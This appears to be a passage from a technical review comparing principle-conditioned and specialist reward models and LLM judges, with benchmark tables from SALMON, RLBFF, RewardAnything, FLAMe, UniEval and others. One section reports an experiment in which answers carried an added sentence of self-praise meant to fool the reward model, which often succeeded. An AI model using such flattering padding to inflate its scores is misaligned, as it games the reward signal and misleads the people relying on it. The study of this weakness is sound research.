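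### From principles to training labels

In 2023, Sun and colleagues trained the SALMON reward model to score an answer given a prompt and a list of principles. The language model that had written the answers also labeled them. For each principle, it chose between two answers, and the difference between the log probabilities of the two choices measured how strongly the principle favored one answer. Sun and colleagues averaged this difference over both orders of the answers, since a language model may be biased toward the answer in one position. Each example's label came from the principle with the largest difference, which could be a negated principle.

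They illustrate the rule with three principles and negate the second.

| Principle | Answer A | Answer B | Ordinary version favors | Version in the example favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A by 1 | A by 1 |
| Ethical (negated) | 3 | 5 | B by 2 | A by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A by 1 | A by 1 |

The negated principle has the largest gap, so the label is A. With the ordinary version of "Ethical", the label would have been B, even though the other two principles favor A.

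This rule gives the model limited practice at applying one principle alone. In the input, a good response is one that meets all the listed criteria, and nothing shows which criterion decided the label. In the negated version, a model that used only conciseness would predict the right label for the wrong reason. In the ordinary version, training would raise B's score even though conciseness, also listed, favors A. A principle that usually produces small gaps rarely decides a label, so the model gets the least practice with the subtlest principles.

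*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) analyzes a related case, in which one label reflects $K$ equally weighted criteria. The gap on any one criterion then makes up only $1/K$ of the overall gap. Fisher information, which measures how precisely one can estimate an unknown quantity from a label, scales with the square of that share. An overall label therefore carries about $1/K^2$ as much information about one criterion as a label for that criterion alone. With three criteria, nine overall labels provide about as much information as one specific label. SALMON's labels are ambiguous in a similar way, though the $1/K^2$ figure doesn't apply to them because SALMON takes the largest gap instead of an average.

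Later systems attach each label to a single principle. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 of them to train RewardAnything. Each training example had one principle, one prompt and a list of answers. Four language models scored and ranked the answers according to the principle. An algorithm then kept the longest ranking in which every pairwise order had enough support, for example from three of the four models. This produced about 4,000 rankings, equivalent to 173,000 comparisons.

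RewardAnything is a version of Qwen3-8B that reads the principle and all the answers together, writes out its reasoning and then scores each answer. Yu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding agreement with the reference rankings. They penalized it most for reversing two answers that were far apart in quality.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its principles from written human feedback instead. The researchers started with a public dataset in which up to three people had written a paragraph of feedback on each answer. A language model extracted the principles from each paragraph, along with the words that supported them and whether the answer satisfied them. For example, a complaint about missing comments in some code became the principle "includes inline comments" with the verdict "no". The researchers dropped partial verdicts and kept a principle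 only if all the other annotators had raised a similar one. This cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 33,000 labels covering 1,414 distinct principles. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126 labels, and the majority agreed with the extracted label in 88.9% of cases.

The RLBFF reward model answers a yes-or-no question about whether an answer satisfies a principle. Its score is

$$r = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

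A 90% probability of "yes" gives a score of 2.2, and a 60% probability gives 0.4, so the model can rank two answers even if it would say "yes" to both. Unlike an ordinary preference model's scores, each score can also be interpreted on its own, because any score above zero means "yes" is more likely than "no".

The 1,414 principles have about 23 labels each on average, but common ones such as clarity and accuracy have many more. Most of the others have too few to train a useful specialist, so pooling is the only practical option for them. The honesty team, by contrast, has enough labels for a specialist.

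### Whether the written principle changes the verdict

Sun and colleagues tested their reward model with several sets of principles and compared it with an unconditioned model. The first two columns come from the public helpfulness and harmlessness data described earlier. For the third, they added a sentence of self-praise to the helpfulness data to try to fool the reward model.

| Principles in the input | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Self-praise |
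|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Harmlessness | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| Avoiding habits such as self-praise | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| None (unconditioned model) | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |

The written principles clearly affect which responses the model prefers. Replacing harmlessness principles with helpfulness ones raised accuracy on helpfulness by 12.9 points and lowered it on harmlessness by 7.1. But with the right principles, the conditioned model beat the unconditioned one by only 0.3 and 0.9 points. The training data also included human comparisons from the same collection as the tests, so the scores don't show how much the model learned from the principles.

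With ordinary principles, self-praise caused errors in the conditioned model far more often than in the unconditioned one. The added sentence described the answer as helpful, accurate and safe, and the conditioned model may have treated this as evidence that the answer satisfied the principles. Adding a principle against such comments fixed most of the problem without new labels, but lowered helpfulness by about two points. A developer can only add such a principle after noticing the flaw.

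Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to train three chatbots from LLaMA-2-70B, each steered by principles for a single aim. The table gives their percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Questions about | Before training | Helpfulness principles | Harmlessness principles | Honesty principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 90 | 92 | 86 | 92 |
| Harmlessness | 91 | 88 | 93 | 91 |
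| Honesty | 77 | 77 | 79 | 80 |

Each version did best, or tied for best, on its own aim, but the gains were only two or three points. Principles for one aim also improved results on others. The honesty principles improved helpfulness as much as the helpfulness principles did, and the harmlessness principles produced most of the gain in honesty.

Sun and colleagues didn't train a matched specialist for any principle. Their results give some support to comparison (a), because the reward model could use new principles, but don't test (b) or (c). The closest thing to a specialist in their tests is Llama 2's safety reward model, which scored 74.7 on harmlessness, 3.5 points above SALMON. It was trained on different data, including Meta's own, so the comparison isn't matched.

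Wang and colleagues compared their conditioned model with an ordinary preference model trained on similar data, with the same prompts and answers. Both models started from Llama-3.3-70B. RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two public tests of reward models, mostly measure whether a model prefers correct answers. PrincipleBench, the researchers' own test, covers seven principles and has 487 pairs of answers in which one satisfies a principle and the other doesn't. Three human annotators agreed on every verdict.

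| Test | Conditioned model | Ordinary preference model |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 83.6 | 78.5 |
| JudgeBench | 76.3 | 68.9 |
| PrincipleBench, all seven principles | 91.6 | 89.5 |
| PrincipleBench, clarity | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| PrincipleBench, avoiding repetition | 100 | 89.7 |
| PrincipleBench, accuracy of facts | 89.4 | 91.5 |

The two models' training data only partly match, since the ordinary model was trained on overall preferences and the conditioned one on filtered labels for principles. The conditioned model was also given different principles for different parts of each benchmark, and some choices were odd, such as "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning problems. When Wang and colleagues used "accuracy of information" throughout, the conditioned model's lead shrank from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. In a smaller experiment with an 8-billion-parameter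 model, the lead was only 1.1 points on each benchmark, even when the principles varied.

The ordinary model scores surprisingly high on PrincipleBench for a model that never receives the principle, so in most pairs the answer that satisfies the principle must also be the better one overall. That makes it hard to use PrincipleBench to distinguish a model that applies the principle from one with a halo effect. On factual accuracy, the principle closest to honesty, the ordinary model did slightly better, but its lead could easily be chance. The published percentages imply a lead of two pairs out of 94.

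### Judging by principles that were not in training

Yu and colleagues tested RewardAnything on the 50 principles they had left out of training. For this test, called RABench, ten language models wrote answers to each prompt while trying to follow the principle. The same four models that had labeled the training data produced the reference rankings. Two people checked every ranking, and the researchers kept only those both accepted. The final test has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 comparisons.

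| Judge | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 62.3 |
| RewardAnything trained and used without principles | 67.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |

The first two rows directly test comparison (a). Training on 150 principles raised accuracy on 50 new ones by 10.6 points. Some of the gain may come from learning the tendencies of the four labeling models, since they also made the reference rankings. The human check limits this problem but can't remove it. GPT-4.1 has a similar advantage because it was one of the four.

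The training method mattered as much as the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same rankings left the model 9 points below its untuned version. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model memorized the examples during fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning taught it something more general. Training on many principles is therefore not enough to produce positive transfer.

Removing the principles from both training and use cut accuracy by 14.5 points. Much of this drop is unsurprising, since the model was tested on judging by a principle it could no longer read. Written criteria can also help even when they don't tell the model which of many principles to apply. In *ToolRM* (2025), a study of reward models for software-tool use, removing a unified set of evaluation criteria from training lowered weighted accuracy from 71.9 to 68.7. The model's average output also shrank from 1,204 to 694 tokens,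 so the criteria may have helped by prompting it to reason for longer.

Yu and colleagues didn't train a specialist for any of their principles, so their results support comparison (a) but not (b) or (c). The results are encouraging for adding a thirteenth principle without labels, but the honesty team can't use them to decide whether to give up its specialist.

Wang and colleagues later tested RewardAnything on PrincipleBench, which uses human labels. It scored 73.5% overall and 61.7% on factual accuracy. A model that compares answers had to choose correctly in both orders, so random guessing would succeed only 25% of the time. RewardAnything could therefore apply short principles from another source, though far from perfectly.

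The wording of a principle can also change the result considerably. Yu and colleagues tried several versions on RM-Bench's hardest pairs, which pit a short correct answer against a detailed, well-formatted wrong one. RewardAnything scored 82.5% when told to consider only accuracy, and 81.6% when told to put accuracy first and use length only to break ties. Asking for answers that were "accurate and detailed" worked worse than the vague "Good responses are preferred", probably because it gave no rule for cases where the two qualities conflict. The best version in that comparison explicitly ranked a correct, concise answer above an incorrect, detailed one. The honesty team's principle should likewise explicitly rank a cold but truthful answer above a warm but misleading one.

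### The specialist in the RLBFF experiment

Of the studies in this section, RLBFF comes closest to testing the argument's conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained one model on a single principle, helpfulness, and compared it with their model trained on many principles, which judged everything by "accuracy of information". They conclude that training on many principles can benefit even users who need only one. They connect this to FLAN, citing Wei and colleagues for the finding that training on multiple tasks doesn't hurt single tasks and sometimes helps.

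| Test | Trained on helpfulness only | Trained on many principles, judging by accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.2 | 84.6 | +10.4 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 82.4 | 80.7 | −1.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | 70.4 | 69.9 | −0.5 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 92.7 | 92.2 | −0.5 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 79.9 | 81.9 | +2.0 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 71.4 | 70.9 | −0.5 |

But the two models judged by different principles. The specialist learned to predict whether annotators would find an answer helpful, while the benchmarks mostly measure correctness. The broad model had an advantage because its principle fitted the benchmarks better. Wang and colleagues had removed helpfulness from the broad model's training data because they thought it described overall quality rather than a particular principle.

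The pattern of gains fits this explanation. The whole improvement on RM-Bench comes from chat, and the broad model did slightly worse in the other three areas. The two models tied at 85.3 on the easy pairs, while the broad model led by 7.4 points on the hard ones, where the wrong answer looks more impressive. A model trained on helpfulness may have learned to favor detail and formatting, and a model asked about accuracy should give them less weight. This could produce the gain even if the model learned nothing about accuracy from the other 1,413 principles.

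The two models trained on similar amounts of data. Their best versions came after 250 and 256 steps of 128 answers, or about 32,000 answers each. The experiment therefore resembles comparison (c) in size, but it tests neither (b) nor (c) because it has no specialist in accuracy. At most, it offers indirect evidence, similar to (a), that broad training can prepare a model for accuracy tests better than training on a different principle. The evidence is indirect because the broad data included accuracy labels and the study gives no score for the untuned model.

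Wang and colleagues could easily run a matched test. For comparison (b), they would train a specialist on only the accuracy labels from their 33,000, then give it and their conditioned model the same accuracy principle on the same test. For (c), they would need to collect enough extra accuracy labels to bring the specialist's total to 33,000. Paul and colleagues used a design of this kind for code, while *LexReward* has specialists but no conditioned model.

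### Varying the number of principles

The FLAN experiments measured the effect of increasing the number of training tasks. RewardAnything's ablations don't measure this for principles, because they either keep all 150 training principles or remove them all. The closest experiment is again in RLBFF, where Wang and colleagues varied how similar the annotators' principles had to be for a label to be kept.

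| Similarity required | Labels kept | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95,000 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.8 | 33,000 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 | 11,000 | 81.9 | 73.7 |

The middle setting did best on both benchmarks. A looser rule kept almost three times as many labels but lowered both scores, presumably because more of the labels reflected one annotator's personal views. The amount of data and its reliability change together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of variety.

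Counting 1,414 principles also overstates the variety, much as counting wordings as tasks did for T0-3B. Many of the principles have similar meanings, such as "accuracy" and "accuracy of information". A fair experiment would count groups of similar principles and change only how many groups supply the additional data. The honesty team could keep its 10,000 honesty labels in every run and add 10,000 others, drawn from one, four or all eleven of its remaining principles. Because the choice of principles matters as well as their number, the team should repeat the one-principle and four-principle runs with different principles.

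### Principles that the reward model writes itself

Some reward models write their own principles instead of receiving them from the user. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed such a model at DeepSeek in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They first tested whether principles improve the judgments of existing language models. Each model judged answers without principles, with principles it wrote itself, and with filtered principles written by GPT-4o. One test used difficult chat questions, and the other measured how well answers followed precise instructions.

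| Judge | Principles | Difficult chat | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| | Self-generated | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| | Self-generated | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Self-generated principles slightly lowered three of the four scores, though they raised Gemma's score on difficult chat by 4.9 points. Filtered principles helped in every case, but the filter relied on the reference labels, because it kept the principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict. The gains show how much a well-chosen principle could help, but a developer can't filter this way in normal use, when the correct ranking is unknown.

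Liu and colleagues then trained Gemma-2-27B to write better principles. They first had the model generate several judgments for each example, discarded the incorrect judgments and the examples it always got right, and fine-tuned it on the rest. Next, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the model scored the best answer highest and −1 if it didn't. With the finished model, they could sample several sets of principles for the same answers and add up the resulting scores.

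This reward doesn't check whether the model applied its principles correctly. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding only the final choice can make a judge worse on single criteria, and a model trained this way could have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that users also can't replace the generated principles with their own. Liu and colleagues' results therefore concern overall quality, and they don't include a comparison with a single-principle specialist. At most they support (a) for overall judgment, and they don't test (b) or (c) for honesty.

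Several systems from 2026 give the criteria a more definite role. *CE-RM* (2026) generates criteria from the user's question alone, before the model considers any answer, and describes this as its most critical component. This also makes the judgment fairer, because every answer to a question is judged by the same criteria and the model can't choose criteria to suit an answer it already prefers. *CDRRM* (2026) uses one model to generate criteria for each pair of answers and fine-tunes a judge on explanations that follow those criteria.

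*AdaPRA* (2026) extends the idea to agents that carry out long data-science projects. Its judge receives the criteria as input and can revise them. Revision could help when the original criteria miss an important step, but it would be risky for the honesty team, because a judge that changed "honest" to "honest and considerate" would bring back the criterion the team wanted to exclude.

Broad principles can also be much less informative than exact rules. The system in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) first compares answers by hard rules, then breaks ties using the average score on its principles. About 41–42% of the pairs tied on the hard rules. On those pairs, the principle scores matched people's preferences only 58–59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tied pairs are probably harder than average, and the scores combined several principles, so this result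 doesn't directly measure how well the judge applies one principle. It still suggests that a judge needs more than a sensible list of principles to make fine distinctions reliably.

These studies compare ways of writing and using criteria. They don't compare training on many criteria with training on one, so they provide no evidence for (b) or (c). A team that has already chosen a conditioned judge can still use them as a guide.

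A general-purpose model with no special training may be a strong competitor to all these systems. *Rubricon* (2026) gave four such models one criterion at a time and compared their verdicts with those of experts on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs. GPT-5 mini agreed most closely with the experts. Its verdicts also agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight repeated runs, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong. For (a), the honesty team should test a current general-purpose model as well as the untuned model the team starts from.

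For yes-or-no judgments, the team also needs a measure that doesn't reward a judge for always giving the more common verdict. After partial verdicts were filtered out of the RLBFF data, 64.6% of the remaining verdicts were "yes", so a judge that always said "yes" would be right almost two-thirds of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. A judge that always said "yes" would score 50% on this measure, the same as random guessing.

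## Taking a broadly trained judge to one narrow use

According to premise 3, reward training meets the conditions under which training on many tasks does no harm. Several groups have trained judges on mixed criteria and then used them for a narrower purpose. Their experiments give some idea of what those conditions are.

### FLAMe and its 102 judging tasks

In 2024, Vu and colleagues at Google trained a judge called FLAMe on 5.3 million human judgments from public datasets. They divided the judgments into 102 tasks, such as choosing the better of two answers, rating an answer's coherence, or deciding whether a news article supports everything in a summary. Every example included a definition of the task and instructions for judging.

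The starting model, PaLM-2-24B, had already been instruction-tuned on the Flan collection, so the experiment measures what judging tasks add to ordinary ones. Training took 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 960,000 in total. Each task's weight was proportional to its size, up to a cap of 65,536 examples, a rule similar to the one T5's developers used.

Vu and colleagues then made a narrower version, FLAMe-RM, for RewardBench, a public test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. They trained FLAMe for 50 more steps on an equal mixture of four datasets, covering general answer quality, mathematics, code and harmlessness. At 8 examples per step, this was only 400 examples, all from datasets FLAMe had already trained on. They also trained another version, FLAMe-Opt-RM, starting again from PaLM-2-24B and using different mixture weights.

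| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-24B | 89.9 | 61.2 | 55.3 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| FLAMe | 94.7 | 66.2 | 88.5 | 94.7 | 86.0 |
| FLAMe-RM | 92.2 | 75.7 | 89.6 | 93.8 | 87.8 |
| FLAMe-Opt-RM | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.2 | 92.5 | 87.0 |

The rise from 62.9 to 86.0 is a type (a) result. About 90% of it came from safety and reasoning, where PaLM-2-24B had scored close to chance. FLAMe's training mixture included closely related data for both, such as harmlessness judgments, pairs of right and wrong math solutions, and pairs of correct and buggy programs. Scores on the two chat categories rose by about five points each.

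Almost all of the further gain from the last 50 steps came from hard chat, while chat and reasoning scores fell slightly. The tuning used so few examples that it probably taught FLAMe little new and mostly changed which of its existing standards it applied.

Neither gain shows that broad training beats narrow training. Vu and colleagues would have needed a PaLM-2-24B trained only on the four final datasets to make comparison (d). RewardBench also covers much more than a single principle.

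In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B on 2.5 million examples of five kinds of judging, which raised its accuracy at evaluating test cases for code by 11.67 points. A final round of tuning on 15,000 code comparisons added another 10.48 points, a gain large enough to suggest that the broad training had left much of the narrow skill unlearned. Again, the reported comparison doesn't include a gpt-oss-20B tuned directly on the 15,000 comparisons, so it is unknown how much the broad stage helped the final judge.

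### Choosing a mixture for the target

For FLAMe-Opt-RM, Vu and colleagues looked for the tasks that helped most on RewardBench:

1. They took a partly trained copy of FLAMe and trained it on one task alone for up to 3,000 steps, repeating this for every task.
2. They rated each task's effect on five parts of RewardBench: 2 for a clear and stable gain, 1 for a slight gain, 0 for no clear effect and −1 for a clear loss.
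3. A task whose ratings added up to at least 5 got a weight of 100,000. A task got another 30,000 for each part of RewardBench on which it was especially helpful. The remaining tasks got 3,000.
4. As an exception, the two most helpful tasks for each of hard chat, code and safety got 200,000.

For example, a task that was helpful in general and especially helpful for hard chat and safety got a weight of $100{,}000 + 2 \times 30{,}000 = 160{,}000$, about 53 times that of one of the remaining tasks.

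FLAMe-Opt-RM trained on this mixture for 5,000 steps with 8 examples per step. It scored 87.0, one point above FLAMe, with about 25 times fewer examples. That count excludes the search, whose 102 trial runs add up to as many as 306,000 steps, ten times the length of FLAMe's full training. Vu and colleagues note that a developer needs only one search per application and could run it on a smaller model.

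They also chose the weights using RewardBench itself, so the 87.0 is not an independent test of the method. RewardBench has no separate development set, and scores on their other tests correlated too weakly with it to serve as a substitute. The weak correlation also means that a judge's score on one kind of judging was a poor guide to its score on another. The honesty team can avoid tuning on its test data by choosing its weights on one set of honesty comparisons and reporting accuracy on another.

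### What the narrower versions lost

Vu and colleagues ran all the versions on eleven other tests. The table shows six of them.

| Test | PaLM-2-24B | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM | FLAMe-Opt-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a continuation of a text (ContrSearch) | 46.0 | 69.9 | 57.5 | 48.7 |
| Choosing a continuation of a text (RankGen) | 58.2 | 62.1 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Rating five attributes of an answer (HelpSteer) | 20.0 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 35.9 |
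| Judging long answers (LFQAEval) | 70.3 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 69.5 |
| Helpful, honest and harmless answers (HHH) | 85.5 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 89.1 |
| Rating summaries (SummFeedback) | 13.3 | 48.0 | 53.1 | 52.3 |

Each narrower version did worse than FLAMe on seven of the eleven tests. Most of the differences are small, and most of the tests have at most 256 examples, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of three points or more. But on ContrSearch, FLAMe-RM lost half of the gain from broad training, and FLAMe-Opt-RM lost nearly all of it. On RankGen, scores rose instead, even though both tests involve choosing the better continuation of a text, so the losses would have been hard to predict from a description of the tests.

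HelpSteer is the closest of these tests to the honesty team's problem because it requires a separate rating for each attribute, such as correctness or verbosity. FLAMe-RM did slightly worse on it, even though HelpSteer comparisons made up a quarter of its final tuning. FLAMe-Opt-RM lost 12.5 points, though its much shorter training may explain part of that. Tuning a judge toward a general benchmark can apparently make it worse at rating single attributes, so a team that wants an honesty judge should do its final tuning on honesty labels.

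### Quality dimensions learned together or in sequence

Unlike the FLAMe experiments, those in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) include specialists. The paper's judge, UniEval, is a T5 model that answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The question sets the criterion, as a written principle does for the reward models that receive one.

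Zhong and colleagues had no large set of human ratings, so they used rules to make training data. They used real summaries as good examples. To make an incoherent summary, they replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary, and to make an inconsistent one, they changed details such as names and numbers. Each dimension had 30,000 examples.

They trained a specialist for each dimension and a joint model on all four. They also trained a model on the four dimensions in sequence, mixing in a little data from the earlier dimensions at each step so that it wouldn't forget them. The table gives each judge's Spearman correlation with human ratings, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

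| Text | Dimension | Specialist | Joint | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Coherence | 0.546 | 0.495 | 0.575 |
| | Consistency with the source | 0.472 | 0.435 | 0.446 |
| | Fluency | 0.433 | 0.419 | 0.449 |
| | Relevance | 0.463 | 0.424 | 0.426 |
| Dialogue | Naturalness | 0.547 | 0.512 | 0.514 |
| | Coherence | 0.607 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| | Engagingness | 0.596 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| | Groundedness | 0.511 | 0.456 | 0.575 |

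This is comparison (b). The joint model did worse than the specialist on seven of the eight dimensions, while the model trained in sequence did better than the specialist on five. On consistency with the source, which is probably the dimension closest to honesty, its own specialist did best.

The benefit of training in sequence doesn't seem to come from training on the target dimension last. For summaries, coherence was trained first and gained the most, while relevance was trained last and lost the most. The published results use only one order for each kind of text, so they can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the dimension.

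Zhong and colleagues also tested each specialist on dimensions it had not been trained on. The relevance specialist's scores correlated with human ratings of coherence at 0.543, almost matching the coherence specialist. The consistency specialist's scores correlated at only 0.176. The rules for making bad examples of relevance and coherence differed only in whether they replaced several sentences or one. How well one criterion substitutes for another can therefore depend on how the developer makes the labels as well as on what the criteria mean.

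These are small models from 2022, and their training labels came from crude rules, but the losses still show that stating the criterion in the input doesn't by itself prevent interference.

### Merging judges trained separately

A judge can also suffer from mixed answer formats. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, wanted one judge that could both rate a single answer from 1 to 5 and choose the better of two answers. Their two training sets shared the same 1,000 written criteria and differed in format. They compared joint training with merging, in which a developer trains two judges separately and averages their weights:

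$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{rating}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{comparison}}.$$

The final models used a variant of this formula. The table gives the average correlation with GPT-4's scores for ratings and the average agreement with people for comparisons.

| Training | Mistral-7B, ratings | Mistral-7B, comparisons | Mixtral-8x7B, ratings | Mixtral-8x7B, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
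| One format only | 0.539 | 72.6 | 0.625 | 75.4 |
| Both formats jointly | 0.485 | 73.1 | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5 | 0.670 | 79.2 |

Joint training made ratings worse at both sizes and hardly changed comparisons. Merging beat single-format training in all four columns. To check whether averaging any two models would help, Kim and colleagues merged pairs of Mistral-7B judges trained on the same format with different random seeds. This slightly lowered the scores, to 0.517 for ratings and 72.2 for comparisons, so the benefit came from combining the formats.

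HHH, whose 221 pairs include some about honesty, is another exception to the averages. The merged Mistral-7B judge agreed with people 74.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the comparison-only judge and 80.1% for the joint judge.

Kim and colleagues split the training by answer format and kept all the criteria in both halves. Their results are a reason for the honesty team to use one answer format throughout, but they don't show whether an honesty judge merged with an empathy judge would still judge honesty as accurately.

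### Judges of images

Some of the most useful evidence comes from a 2026 study at Meta, *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. Wu, Kan and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL on six yes-or-no tasks about images. They trained specialists and a joint judge with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, then did the same with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the judge for reasoning first and reaching the right verdict. They continued all training until results on validation data stopped improving, which makes this a fairer version of comparison (b) than most.

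The scores are macro-F1, which, like balanced accuracy, gives the "yes" and "no" classes equal importance.

| Task | Supervised, specialist | Supervised, joint | Reinforcement learning, specialist | Reinforcement learning, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image look natural? | 78.6 | 81.8 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Is its technical quality good? | 77.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Does the scene make sense? | 78.1 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
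| Does it match the text? (SeeTRUE) | 80.4 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| Does it match the text? (ImageReward) | 65.0 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| Is it safe? | 90.3 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 85.2 |

The first three tasks apply different criteria to images from one benchmark, much as the honesty team applies twelve principles to the same answers. Supervised joint training improved each task by three to four points. Part of this gain could come from overlap between training and test images, if the researchers split the images separately for each criterion.

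When both were trained with reinforcement learning, the joint judge did about as well as the specialists, beating them on three of the six tasks and scoring 0.2 points lower on average. Wu and colleagues nonetheless describe it as the best overall. Joint training may have helped the supervised judges mainly by reducing overfitting, so it would add less where reinforcement learning had already reduced it.

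In another test, the judges, which had trained on single images, had to choose between two images by either safety or match with a text. On safety, the untuned model scored 73.1, the supervised joint judge 49.4 and the joint judge trained by reinforcement learning 82.2. Training on six tasks did not prevent the supervised judge's drop, because all six used single images. The test didn't include the reinforcement-learning specialists, so the other joint judge's higher score may be due to the training method rather than the mixture of tasks.

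Specialist judges can be just as fragile. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that fine-tuning a judge on one task with a fixed prompt turned it into a classifier for that task that generalized poorly. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports an extreme case. Judges that learned to find the step where an error occurred reached nearly 100% accuracy, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points on records in which the task continued and the error step stayed the same. The honesty team should therefore compare its broad judge and its specialist on new kinds of prompts as well as on held-out examples of the old ones.

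### A judge for a known test set

A judge can be narrower still if the developer knows exactly which inputs it will evaluate. In *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) developed the Specialist method for translation tests that researchers reuse for years. To judge a new translation of a sentence, they prompt a general-purpose model, without fine-tuning it, with human ratings of other systems' translations of the same sentence.

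The judge marked the erroneous characters in translations with an F1 score of 51.6 on the 2023 test set and 35.6 on the 2024 one, 54% and 119% higher than XCOMET, the best earlier method. Three rated translations per sentence, given as examples, were enough to beat XCOMET. When the researchers shuffled the examples among the sentences, the 2023 score fell to 34.7, so most of the gain came from matching each example to its sentence.

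The judge did more than copy errors from its examples. The Specialist method scored 45.7 for English to German, while a program that marked every error from the examples that reappeared in the new translation scored 27.6. But the Specialist method's score fell to 30.8 when the examples came from a different human rater than the test ratings, so it had adapted to one person's habits as well as to the sentences.

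The honesty team can use this method on a fixed set of test prompts, for instance to compare successive versions of a chatbot. It is less suitable for a reward model that has to handle new prompts. Fine-tuned judges have a milder form of the same problem. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that all the models it tested lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training.

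Examples in the prompt can help with single criteria too. *AutoMetrics* (2025) reports that, on the same four summary dimensions that UniEval judges, a judge with examples in its prompt agrees with people more than a fine-tuned metric does. For coherence, the agreement scores are 0.226 and 0.104. A model prompted with a few honesty comparisons is therefore another low-effort baseline for the team.

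### Conditions that favor transfer to one criterion

In *X-Eval*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-T5 to judge text on 14 aspects and tested it on those and 13 new ones. They trained it to give scores, comparisons, rankings and yes-or-no answers, but used only yes-or-no answers in the final tests.

Including a written definition of each aspect helped more on new aspects than on familiar ones. For whole conversations rated on new aspects, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.399 without definitions to 0.445 with them. For summaries rated on familiar aspects, it rose from 0.441 to 0.476. The version without definitions also trained on fewer answer formats, so the definitions may not account for all of the improvement.

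Mixing formats helped here, unlike in *Prometheus 2*. Dropping any one of the four formats lowered the average correlation from 0.436 to between 0.392 and 0.411. Dropping yes-or-no questions, the format used in the tests, lowered it no more than dropping comparisons or rankings did.

The table lists seven conditions and shows whether experiments on judges or reward models have shown that each one helps, or whether this is inferred from other evidence.

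| Condition | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The input states the criterion | Shown | Judges do far better on conflicting pairs when they receive the criterion |
| The target has few examples | Inferred | The pooling calculation and results on language tasks |
| The other criteria are related to the target | Shown for using a judge on a new criterion, inferred for joint training | UniEval's relevance specialist could judge coherence, but its consistency specialist could not |
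| The mixture weights suit the target | Shown for overall preference, inferred for one criterion | FLAMe-Opt-RM |
| Training and use share an answer format | Shown for supervised training, with exceptions | The image judges' safety scores and *Prometheus 2*, but not *X-Eval* |
| The model is large enough | Shown in some model families | Smaller losses in larger models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness |
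| Training ends with a short tuning on the target | Shown to improve a broad judge, inferred to beat a specialist | FLAMe-RM and the code judge, with Flan-T5 as the analogy |

Results from the image judges suggest that the number of training examples may affect whether a task benefits from joint training. The two tasks that got worse with supervised joint training had the most examples, 6,194 and 7,298, while the four that improved had between 4,839 and 5,544. But the sizes are close and the tasks differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

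For a single use, the best weights favor the tasks that help the target, so "balanced" weights need not be equal. FLAMe-Opt-RM's weights favored such tasks and were very unequal.

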